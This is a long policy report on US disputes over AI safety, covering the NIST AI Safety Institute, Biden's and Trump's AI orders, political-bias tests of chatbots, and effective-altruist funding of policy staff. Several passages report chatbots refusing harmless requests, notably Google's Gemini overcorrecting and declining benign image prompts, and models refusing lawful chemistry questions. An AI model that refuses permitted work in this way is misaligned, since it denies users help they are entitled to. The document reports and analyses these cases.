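His evidence from a chatbot was less convincing. FIRE had asked ChatGPT to write a poem on why each subcommittee member was the best politician in the country, and he testified that it refused only for some Republicans, including Jordan. Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, then submitted ChatGPT poems praising Jordan and ten other Republicans. Chatbots can answer the same request differently on different tries, so neither side proved much. Any bias would also have come from OpenAI, and nobody at the hearing showed that a federal official had asked for it.

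### Andreessen and the word "safety"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had compared AI rules to social media censorship more than a year before Cruz did. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in AI companies including xAI and Mistral AI. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he warned, "Don't let the thought police suppress A.I." (Fortune, 2023).

Andreessen distinguished two groups in that essay. The first feared that AI would kill everyone, and he called it a cult. The second wanted to stop AI from producing hate speech and misinformation. He used "AI safety" for the first group's concern and "AI alignment" for the second's, though most researchers use those terms differently. He compared the second group to the "trust and safety" teams at social media companies, which decide what users may post. He wrote that concerns about hate speech and misinformation were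 being "directly transferred from the social media context" to AI.

He accepted that every platform needs some restrictions, for example on child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argued that any system for removing terrible content would attract agencies and activists who wanted to remove more. He called this slippery slope "an inevitability". He thought the stakes were higher for AI than for social media because AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

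This is a reasonable warning, but "inevitability" is too strong. For example, CISA stopped forwarding posts in 2022, before any court made it do so. Alan Jacobs, a writer and scholar who annotated the essay, also objected that the people most worried about AI are not those who want speech codes. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in extinction risk who is hardly "woke". Andreessen had partly allowed for this by treating the groups separately.

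Andreessen soon became less careful. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a single "mass demoralization campaign", as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). The list also included sustainability and tech ethics. 404 Media quoted him as saying that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. In *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (November 5, 2024), Horowitz and Andreessen were still discussing conflicts within the AI safety community over censorship, which suggests they knew the community was divided.

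A month later, Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that AI companies had been "building a censorship machine" from the start and that this was "100 percent intentional". He said that many of the people who had censored social media had moved to AI, and that names like "trust and safety" disguised what they did. Weiss's outlet, The Free Press, promoted the episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, with his claim that AI censorship is "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship. David Sacks, whom Trump had just chosen as his adviser on AI, shared a clip of the interview with the words "Make Orwell Fiction Again", according to MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship.

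Andreessen was talking about companies, and his main example was Google's Gemini, which had produced images of George Washington as a black man. But the word "safety" made it easy to extend the accusation to a government office that tested whether models could help with cyberattacks. In his 2023 essay, he had warned that executives of big AI companies might support rules to shut out competitors, and that paid safety experts had reasons to spread alarm. As an investor in AI startups, he also had a financial interest in light regulation, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

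### Harris at Bletchley

The critics' most useful quotation came from Vice President Kamala Harris, who had a leading role in the administration's AI policy. On November 2, 2023, she told reporters at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley, in England, that "one of the greatest threats to democracy is mis- and disinformation", and that AI could make it very hard for people to tell what was fact. In his letter, Cruz presented this as part of her answer about AI's "existential threats".

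Commerce had announced the AI Safety Institute only a day earlier. Harris had also defined AI risks to include threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to "humanity as a whole". One of the administration's most senior officials had publicly connected AI safety with disinformation, so the critics did not invent the connection.

Still, in the words Cruz quoted, Harris described a danger and did not propose removing anything. Someone worried that a fake video will mislead voters could want to label it or publish the real one. Harris's broad definition of AI risk also wasn't in the order. Cruz cited the order's instruction to NIST to write standards for AI risks, then used Harris's words to explain "AI risks". The order's own examples of dangerous capabilities were all catastrophic, although it mentioned disinformation and discrimination elsewhere.

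Cruz also overstated the reporting requirement. He was right that it applied to companies that only planned to build a covered model, but the computing threshold limited it to very large models, so it did not apply to every company developing AI. Companies had to hand over their test results, but the order set no score that a model had to reach, so a chatbot would not have failed for giving conservative answers.

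### What the institute asked of developers

The institute had already published its draft guidance on misuse, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), when Cruz and the House staff wrote. The institute advised developers to work out how someone might misuse a model, protect the model from theft, measure the danger and manage it before release, and then watch for misuse and report on it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on draft guidelines*, the risks included weapons development and offensive cyberattacks.

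The institute issued a second draft in January 2025. The draft added one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse, according to the notice reprinted by FR Tracker (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on updated guidelines* describes the contents as voluntary best practices, which developers had no legal duty to follow.

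This guidance did affect speech in one sense. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous experiment may also refuse a student's harmless question about the same chemistry, and much of that information is lawful to publish. Civil libertarians can reasonably object to models that refuse too much. That objection concerns how much hazardous knowledge models should share, and it has little to do with suppressing conservative opinions.

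The institute's work on synthetic content came closer to what the critics feared. Biden's order defined synthetic content as information, including text, that algorithms have generated or significantly altered, according to a Baker McKenzie client summary. In November 2024, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed ways of showing where such content came from, including attaching a record of a file's origin and later edits, and adding a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. It also covered visible labels and tools for spotting unlabeled AI-made content. Digital Policy Alert notes that the report also dealt with preventing some outputs, and its examples are sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.

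Most of these techniques provide information about how something was made, not whether it is true. An AI-made campaign advertisement would carry the same watermark whether its claims were true or false. Platforms could still abuse the technology, for example by hiding everything with an AI label during an election. A faulty detector could also lead people to dismiss a genuine photograph as fake. Those are good reasons to watch how platforms use these tools, but NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* surveyed technical methods and did not order any platform to use them.

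The institute also worked more openly than CISA had when CISA forwarded posts by email. It published its misuse guidance in draft, and anyone could object. NIST had done the same with the synthetic content report. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, responded to the synthetic content draft in *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) and to the second misuse draft in CDT (2025). When the institute announced the second misuse draft on NIST's website, it said it was committed to "broad input" and to advancing American leadership in AI.

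The institute's December 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. Neither that evaluation nor its earlier one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored a model's views on elections, vaccines or any other political question.

### The people in common

Cruz had stronger support for his claim that some of the same organizations had worked on both disinformation and AI. The Department of Homeland Security gave RAND a contract in September 2021 to study which of the department's missions were vulnerable to misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. In June 2022 it gave RAND another, without competition, to develop a research agenda on the subject. Both contracts were for research, and the only support Cruz cited for linking them to censorship was the concerns of "watchdog groups" about similar awards.

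His best document was an April 2024 RAND paper by Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra on generative AI as a threat to reliable information. They suggested that the government consider "requirements for basic content moderation regimes" on AI platforms. It could set rules for training data or require filters on what users ask and what models answer. It could also make developers liable for their models' content. A conservative could fairly call this a proposal for the government to regulate what chatbots may say.

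The first author of the institute's synthetic content report, which came out two months after Cruz's letter, is also named Bilva Chandra. This gives critics a more direct link to the institute than any Cruz had described. But the report compared technical methods and created no requirements for content moderation, so it did not simply carry over the RAND paper's ideas. The RAND paper also appeared almost six months after Biden signed his order, so it can't show what the order was meant to do. Helmus and Chandra warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider legislation.

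### When voluntary testing becomes pressure

The critics' concern about government pressure could apply to the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic even though they were not legally binding. At the February 2024 hearing, Jordan argued that Facebook and YouTube had given in to the White House because they needed its goodwill on other policies. AI companies could be in the same position. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of advanced chips and, under Biden's order, was responsible for the mandatory reports. A company might therefore accept a suggestion from the institute that it would reject from a university laboratory, even if nobody threatened it.

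Eisen told the subcommittee that the First Amendment allows the government to tell AI companies its views "about safety or other concerns". That fits the Supreme Court's rule that officials may persuade but not coerce. But an outsider often can't tell persuasion from coercion without seeing the messages, and the public could not follow every exchange because the institute shared its findings with developers before release.

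The best evidence for the critics would be a message in which the institute asked a company to change its model's answers on a disputed political question, especially with evidence that the company feared the consequences of refusing. Cruz cited no such evidence. He wrote two weeks after the institute announced the two agreements, but he based his argument on the order's reporting requirement. The agreements that the House staff cited show that the institute had access and could make suggestions, but not that it used either to influence political speech.

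The critics have a stronger case when they warn about what a future government might do. Officials who want chatbots to favor their side could use an office that sees models before the public does. Congress could reduce that risk by barring the office from advising companies on political content and requiring it to publish its other advice once a model is released. Democrats would have as much reason as Republicans to want such rules. Speaking about government pressure on platforms, Lukianoff told the subcommittee that his own side would "immediately get this" once a Republican administration tried it.

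## How AI safety was linked to "woke AI"

The issue of bias gave critics another reason to distrust AI safety. Federal work on AI covered both unfair treatment and dangerous capabilities, and Biden's officials often described the two together. When Google's Gemini chatbot drew black Vikings in February 2024, many Republicans saw an example of what "safe" AI would look like. Trump's administration later wrote rules for the AI that federal agencies buy and told NIST to remove several subjects from its main guidance on AI risk. The purchasing rules were in effect by late 2026, but NIST had not finished its revision.

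### Bias in NIST's framework

NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* on January 26, 2023, nine months before Biden's AI order and the AI Safety Institute. Congress had asked for the framework in a 2020 law, and using it is voluntary. It lists "safe" and "fair with their harmful biases managed" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system, so a system could be safe in NIST's sense and still be unfair.

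NIST's examples of harmful bias are mostly mundane. AI can affect whether someone gets into a school, a bank loan or a rented home, and it may do worse for groups that are scarce in its training data. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides bias into three categories, which are easiest to see with a lender that trains a model on its old loans:

- **Systemic bias** comes from institutions and society. If the bank used to avoid certain neighborhoods, its records will reflect that.
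- **Computational and statistical bias** comes from errors such as unrepresentative samples. If the records include few rural borrowers, the model may misjudge them.
- **Human-cognitive bias** comes from how people use the output. A loan officer may trust the score too much and ignore other evidence.

NIST wrote that each kind of bias can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. A conservative could accept nearly all of this, since a lender that rejects people because of their race breaks the law whether or not it uses software to decide.

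Other passages were easier to attack. NIST wrote that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity", and many conservatives understand "equity" to mean equal results for every group. Under the framework's GOVERN 3 category, organizations prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. NIST's idea of a diverse team included different disciplines and expertise as well as demographics, but the category used the vocabulary of corporate diversity programs, which Republicans were already campaigning against.

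### Equity in Biden's order

Biden's AI order made the connection more political. Besides its general commitment to equity, it directed agencies to address discrimination by software in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and tenant screening. In 2024 the White House budget office sent agencies a memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which focused particularly on risks "affecting the rights and safety of the public".

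The same documents covered security and equity for a practical reason. An agency that buys a system to screen benefit claims needs to know whether it is secure and whether it wrongly rejects people. But combining the subjects made it hard to support the security work without appearing to support the equity work, and Republicans who disliked the equity work had little reason to distinguish the two.

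Many of the researchers did not see themselves as one movement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the harms of language models, replied that the letter distracted from harms that were "real and present", such as the exploitation of workers. They also criticized its links to longtermism. Some researchers on catastrophic risk think biased software is a much smaller problem than losing control of AI.

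The two camps have competed for attention and funding, though some people work on both problems. A politician who thought of them as one lobby might distrust safety work on biological weapons because of a mistake made in the name of diversity.

### The Gemini images

In early February 2024, Google let Gemini users generate images of people. Gizmodo (2024) described results that included black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings, along with apparent refusals to draw white people. Google paused the feature on February 22. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) apologized for images that were "inaccurate or even offensive".

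Image generators learn from existing pictures, so they can reproduce stereotypes. A model asked for a doctor, for example, might draw a white man nearly every time. Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Raghavan gave two reasons for the failure. Google's tuning had not accounted for requests that "should clearly not show a range", such as pictures of a particular historical group. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

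Google said it had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a note to staff that some responses had "shown bias" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). His planned fixes included "robust evals and red-teaming", kinds of testing that Biden's order also promoted.

The episode was very useful to Republicans because people could see what was wrong without technical knowledge. It also gave them stronger evidence for a complaint that had previously rested on more ambiguous chatbot answers. One of the world's largest technology companies had tried to correct for one bias and produced another, and its own testing had not stopped the release. A year later, Vice President JD Vance brought up AI's portrayal of George Washington as black at an international AI summit in Paris.

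It was much weaker evidence against the government. Google attributed the failure to its own tuning, and the AI Safety Institute had only just gained a director and had no testing agreements yet.

Ted Cruz directly linked diversity to the institute. In 2024, he offered an amendment on equity rules for AI. The following year, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had received federal grants to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI". In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he noted that the group belonged to the institute's consortium, which he said had asked members to promote AI "fairness". He wrote that the real aim was a framework for "policing speech considered objectionable by left-wing arbiters".

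Cruz had documents to support part of his claim. When the group announced its grants in February 2024, it said they would advance Biden's order, and it praised the administration for prioritizing "equity principles". After Trump ordered agencies to end equity-related grants, the group retitled the announcement to refer to privacy technology instead. The change looks like an attempt to hide an embarrassing association. But the consortium was large, and one member's views on equity are weak evidence of what the institute tested. In the parts of his letter that the committee quoted, Cruz did not identify any speech that the consortium had tried to restrict.

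### Trump's order and its two principles

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". Its first example, plainly a reference to Gemini, was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Its second was "another AI model" that would not celebrate the achievements of white people, although Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* linked to a story about Gemini doing much the same.

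The order told agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that developers had built according to two principles:

1. **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
2. **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

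The second principle has important exceptions. A model may write a progressive speech if a user requests one. A vendor can also comply by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), its specifications or its test results, which makes the rule partly about openness. The principle covers only what developers do intentionally, so a model that leans left because of its training data might not violate it.

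The definition of DEI is harder to apply. It includes discrimination by race or sex, which few people would defend, but also the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A truthful model must be able to explain those concepts and the evidence for and against them. Brookings published a critique that questioned what the ban on "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice and contrasted the ban with Biden's concern about unlawful discrimination.

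### From the order to contracts

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The guidance was drier in tone than the order. It restated the second principle without the words "such as DEI" and relied mainly on paperwork.

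When an agency buys an LLM, it must get the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way to report bad answers. It can also ask about system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which would include a US state's. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract.

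OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also does not cover agencies' work on general standards for testing AI, so it did not govern how the government's AI center designed its own tests. Pressure on the center to look for "ideological bias" came through a revised agreement with its outside partners and through Trump's AI Action Plan.

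Some critics thought the guidance was too weak. Hickok (2026) argued that it let vendors evaluate themselves and did too little about existing contracts. OMB had asked agencies to amend those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them.

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. The clause's "unbiased AI principles" were among the industry's main objections, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). GSA then removed most uses of that phrase and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately.

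GSA can still test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and agencies can suspend its use at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias or weaken safety guardrails. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, but a formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

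The Pentagon followed a day later with an October 20 memo that gave purchasing staff template language for applying the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase. Fifteen months after the order, its principles had become contract terms, though milder ones than Trump's language suggested.

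### The unfinished revision

Trump released the AI Action Plan, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the Risk Management Framework, on the same day as the order. This has gone more slowly. In July 2026 NIST's online text still included the GOVERN 3 category on diversity and inclusion, and in August its site still described a revised version as in progress. By the end of September, NIST had retitled its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), to match the government's new term, but the page still listed the framework under its old name.

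NIST kept working on AI risk in the meantime. In April 2026 it published a plan for a companion guide on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

Removing GOVERN 3 would be easy, but the section on harmful bias is harder because the instruction mentions DEI but not bias. NIST could delete the word "equity" and keep its advice about unrepresentative samples. That advice would help a company find bias against any group, including white or conservative users. If NIST removed the whole section, agencies would have less guidance on finding the bias that Trump ordered them to avoid.

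### Measuring political slant

There is decent evidence that American users have seen language models as left-leaning. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Democrats saw it less strongly. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users found the answers less slanted.

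Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and those of Elon Musk's xAI the second most, even though Musk had promised an alternative to "woke" AI. This suggests that training data or the people who rate answers during training can introduce slant without anyone intending it. Google's models were among the closest to neutral, about a year after the Gemini images. But the study measured perceptions, so an accurate answer could count as slanted if people disliked it.

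Anthropic took a different approach in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025). It compared how a model handles matching requests from opposite sides, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. OMB mentions prompt pairs as a test that agencies can ask vendors about. A pair on voter identification, invented here as an illustration, would work like this:

1. The tester asks the model for a persuasive essay arguing that voter ID laws protect elections.
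2. In a separate conversation, the tester asks for one arguing that the same laws keep eligible people from voting.
3. A second model, acting as a grader, reads both essays. It checks whether they are equally detailed, well supported and willing to make the case.
4. If the first essay is a single paragraph full of warnings and the second is a confident page with evidence, the pair counts as uneven. If both are confident pages, it counts as even-handed.

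The score is the share of even-handed pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, so about 68 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also counted refusals, since a model could treat both sides equally by refusing to help either. All these models are now old. Anthropic also designed the test and used its own model as the main grader, although it checked the grades against those of other models.

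OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from a range of political positions. A grading model checked the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. This estimate is consistent with the finding that users saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, because most questions to ChatGPT are not about politics and even a strong political slant would affect only a small share of its answers.

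These tests disagree partly because "neutral" can mean that users of both parties see no slant, that a model helps both sides equally, or that it expresses no opinions. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Results also depend on the choice and form of the questions. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models gave different answers to a well-known political questionnaire when they could respond freely instead of choosing from fixed options.

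The hardest cases are those where one side is wrong about a fact. If a user asks whether Trump won the 2020 election, truth-seeking requires the model to say that he lost rather than treat yes and no equally, even if many users see the answer as partisan. Trump's two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, conflict on such questions unless neutrality applies only to values and unsettled evidence. Even then, someone has to decide which questions are settled, a problem that Homeland Security's disinformation board never solved.

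### Is this also government pressure?

Critics of the order can use the same argument Republicans made about Biden. A government that decides which chatbot answers are ideological, and pays only for models that avoid them, is influencing speech. Developers often build one underlying model for all their customers, so a change made to win a federal contract could reach everybody. Greg Lukianoff warned Congress about something similar in 2024.

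The administration's reply, in the order itself, is that although the government should be slow to regulate how models sold to the public behave, as a buyer it has an obligation not to purchase models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. An agency can reasonably insist that a chatbot answering questions about veterans' benefits not express political views. Companies that dislike the terms can still sell to everyone else, and because they can comply through disclosure, they don't have to adopt the government's views.

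This is a good answer for a model that only the government uses, but it is less convincing when a contract affects the public version. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what a recipient says outside the funded program. It is uncertain whether a court would apply that ruling to a shared AI model, and a company could avoid the question by giving agencies a separately configured version.

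Trump also undercut the claim that he was acting only as a customer. At the signing, he urged every American company to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). Encouragement is lawful, and Biden's officials had described their requests to social media companies the same way. But AI developers need a president's goodwill at least as much as the platforms did, and GSA's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" gives officials wide discretion over what counts as a violation.

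## How effective-altruist funding and partners became a liability

Biden's AI order directed agencies to take more than 100 actions, many within months, but the government had few AI specialists, so officials looked for help at think tanks, universities and nonprofits. Several of these took money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy, the largest funder with ties to effective altruism (EA). In late 2023 journalists, academics on the left and House members of both parties questioned this arrangement. By the end of 2024 Ted Cruz had made it part of his case against Biden's order. The critics showed that the sums were large and reached people close to federal AI policy, but they had much less evidence that the money bought particular decisions.

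### Grants to fellows, RAND and testing groups

Open Philanthropy first placed people in Washington through a fellowship of its own. It advertised the program as a way to build a community working on its longtermist priorities in US policy, especially AI and biosecurity. According to its grant page, the 2022 group of 15 fellows cost $2,869,940. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. None went to NIST or anywhere else in the Commerce Department.

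The fellows were more varied than later critics suggested. Open Philanthropy's published profiles include an astrophysicist from the chipmaker Nvidia, a nonproliferation lawyer, and a researcher on algorithmic fairness who joined a project on equity in government technology. Others came from institutions in the small community that critics had in mind, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The fellow who went to CISA had worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which Republicans later accused of helping CISA censor Americans. She had also led a research team for H.R. McMaster, one of Trump's former national security advisers.

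The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs a similar program. It trains fellows in policy, pays them for one or two years and matches them with agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, records $11.8 million in 2023 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Horizon's two largest gifts in 2024 came from National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage charitable accounts for donors whose names don't have to appear in the filings.

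RAND received more than Horizon, with two gifts from Open Philanthropy totaling $16 million. The first, $5.5 million in April 2023, was for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he used it to start a technology policy training program and a research fund. The second, $10.5 million, came in October, the month Biden signed the order. Matheny divided it among RAND's graduate school, a new center for China studies and the same two programs, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

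Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* puts Good Ventures' total for 2023 and 2024 at $39.3 million, more than three-quarters of the grant money to RAND that it found for 2020 to 2024. These figures leave out government contracts, which bring in most of RAND's income. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, after the controversy.

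Open Philanthropy let Matheny spend the money as he liked, so it did not choose RAND's individual studies. But it picked him to make those decisions, and said it had been impressed by his earlier work, including his time in the White House. A donor has little need to give instructions if it funds someone with similar priorities.

The money took a less direct path to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. According to Giving What We Can, a group that encourages charitable giving, METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano led before he joined the AI Safety Institute. Open Philanthropy gave that center two grants, of $1.25 million and $265,000.

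METR's published donor list does not include Open Philanthropy, but it does include other funders with EA ties, such as Longview Philanthropy. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, used to be an unpaid adviser to METR, as METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses.

METR joined the institute's large consortium. In September 2024 it also commented on the institute's draft misuse guidance, suggesting more advice on safeguards and on how to draw out a model's full capabilities. Anyone could comment, so this shows shared interests more than special access.

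Open Philanthropy also funded groups that publicly argued for AI policies. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety in November 2022. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* traced money from Open Philanthropy through another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, to the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. But not every group that wanted rules for advanced AI depended on Moskovitz. Semafor also found a new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose co-founder said he was paying for it himself.

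### How an IPA assignment works

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a nonprofit, or a state or local government. An assignment usually goes like this:

1. The agency, the outside employer and the worker sign an agreement that covers the job, its length (at first up to two years) and who pays.
2. The worker takes orders from the agency but often stays on the employer's payroll.
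3. The employer bears the cost, or the agency reimburses some or all of it.

Federal conflict-of-interest law covers borrowed workers' own investments and their employer's finances, but it generally does not cover the interests of the employer's donors, who worried the critics.

Benjamin Buchanan's career shows both the strength and the limits of their concern. Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and used an IPA assignment to bring in Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to help write AI policy. At about the same time, Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives this account,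 based partly on records the Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

The same records weaken the claim that Moskovitz was paying a White House salary. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The Washington Examiner suggested a conflict of interest because Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep such limits. But many Republicans also wanted to keep those chips from China, so his work on the limits is weak evidence that he was serving a donor. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

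The critics had a stronger case when they complained about secrecy. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the government's personnel office lacked complete data on these assignments and did not know how often agencies used them. Without central records, Congress could not easily find out which officials had outside employers, let alone who funded those employers.

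### Politico's articles of October and December 2023

In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then leading work on AI legislation with three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

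*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized these findings for Fortune readers and described the influence as covert. That word is too strong, because the program's funder published a list of its first fellows and their host offices, though a voter who called one of those offices would probably not have known about the program. Politico established who was paying and where the fellows worked. The placements were bipartisan, and their effect is harder to determine, since senators choose their own staff and some of these senators may have wanted help with ideas they already held.

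Politico's second major article, in December, reported that RAND had played a central part in drafting Biden's order, including its reporting requirement, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND did not deny helping. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described its job as researching important subjects and sharing the results. In his September 2024 letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a spokesman later described it as only initial recommendations for some provisions.

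Even the smaller version matters, because the first draft of a rule often determines what officials argue about later. One AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from providing technical assistance to running an "influence operation" by acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions". Liberty Nation, a conservative site, quoted the passage.

However, think tanks routinely offer governments draft policies, and Biden's staff could accept or reject RAND's. To show that Open Philanthropy had bought the reporting rule, critics would need evidence that it asked RAND to propose one, or that RAND changed its advice to please its funder. The October gift's date looks suspicious, but part of the money went to programs that the April gift had started.

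### The House Science Committee's letter

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the institute's plans to fund outside research. Politico reported that they were concerned about a planned partnership between NIST and RAND. The signers were three Republicans and three Democrats, including the chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

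The House lawmakers praised NIST and did not question whether it should work on AI safety, but they objected to the quality of the field. They wrote that its findings were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by responding to expert criticism, and that its researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to avoid funding research that used invalid tests, did little to reduce risk, or was kept secret by companies. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they also asked for a briefing on how the institute would award grants.

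DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the lawmakers' letter to RAND and its EA ties, but in the passages Nextgov quoted, the lawmakers did not name RAND or point to a flawed RAND study. NIST replied publicly that it was considering a competitive process for choosing research partners and had made no decisions.

I think this was the most useful criticism of the network, because NIST could act on it. The agency could open grants to competition, require outside review and publish the methods, regardless of who funded the researchers. The institute later published draft guidance for comment and explained how it tested models, which answered part of the concern.

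The signers of the December letter were not trying to shut the institute down. In February 2024 two of them, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked House appropriators for another $10 million to establish it. Lofgren, who had also signed the letter, joined their request, along with one more Democrat and two more Republicans, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

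### Cruz's letters about outside-paid staff

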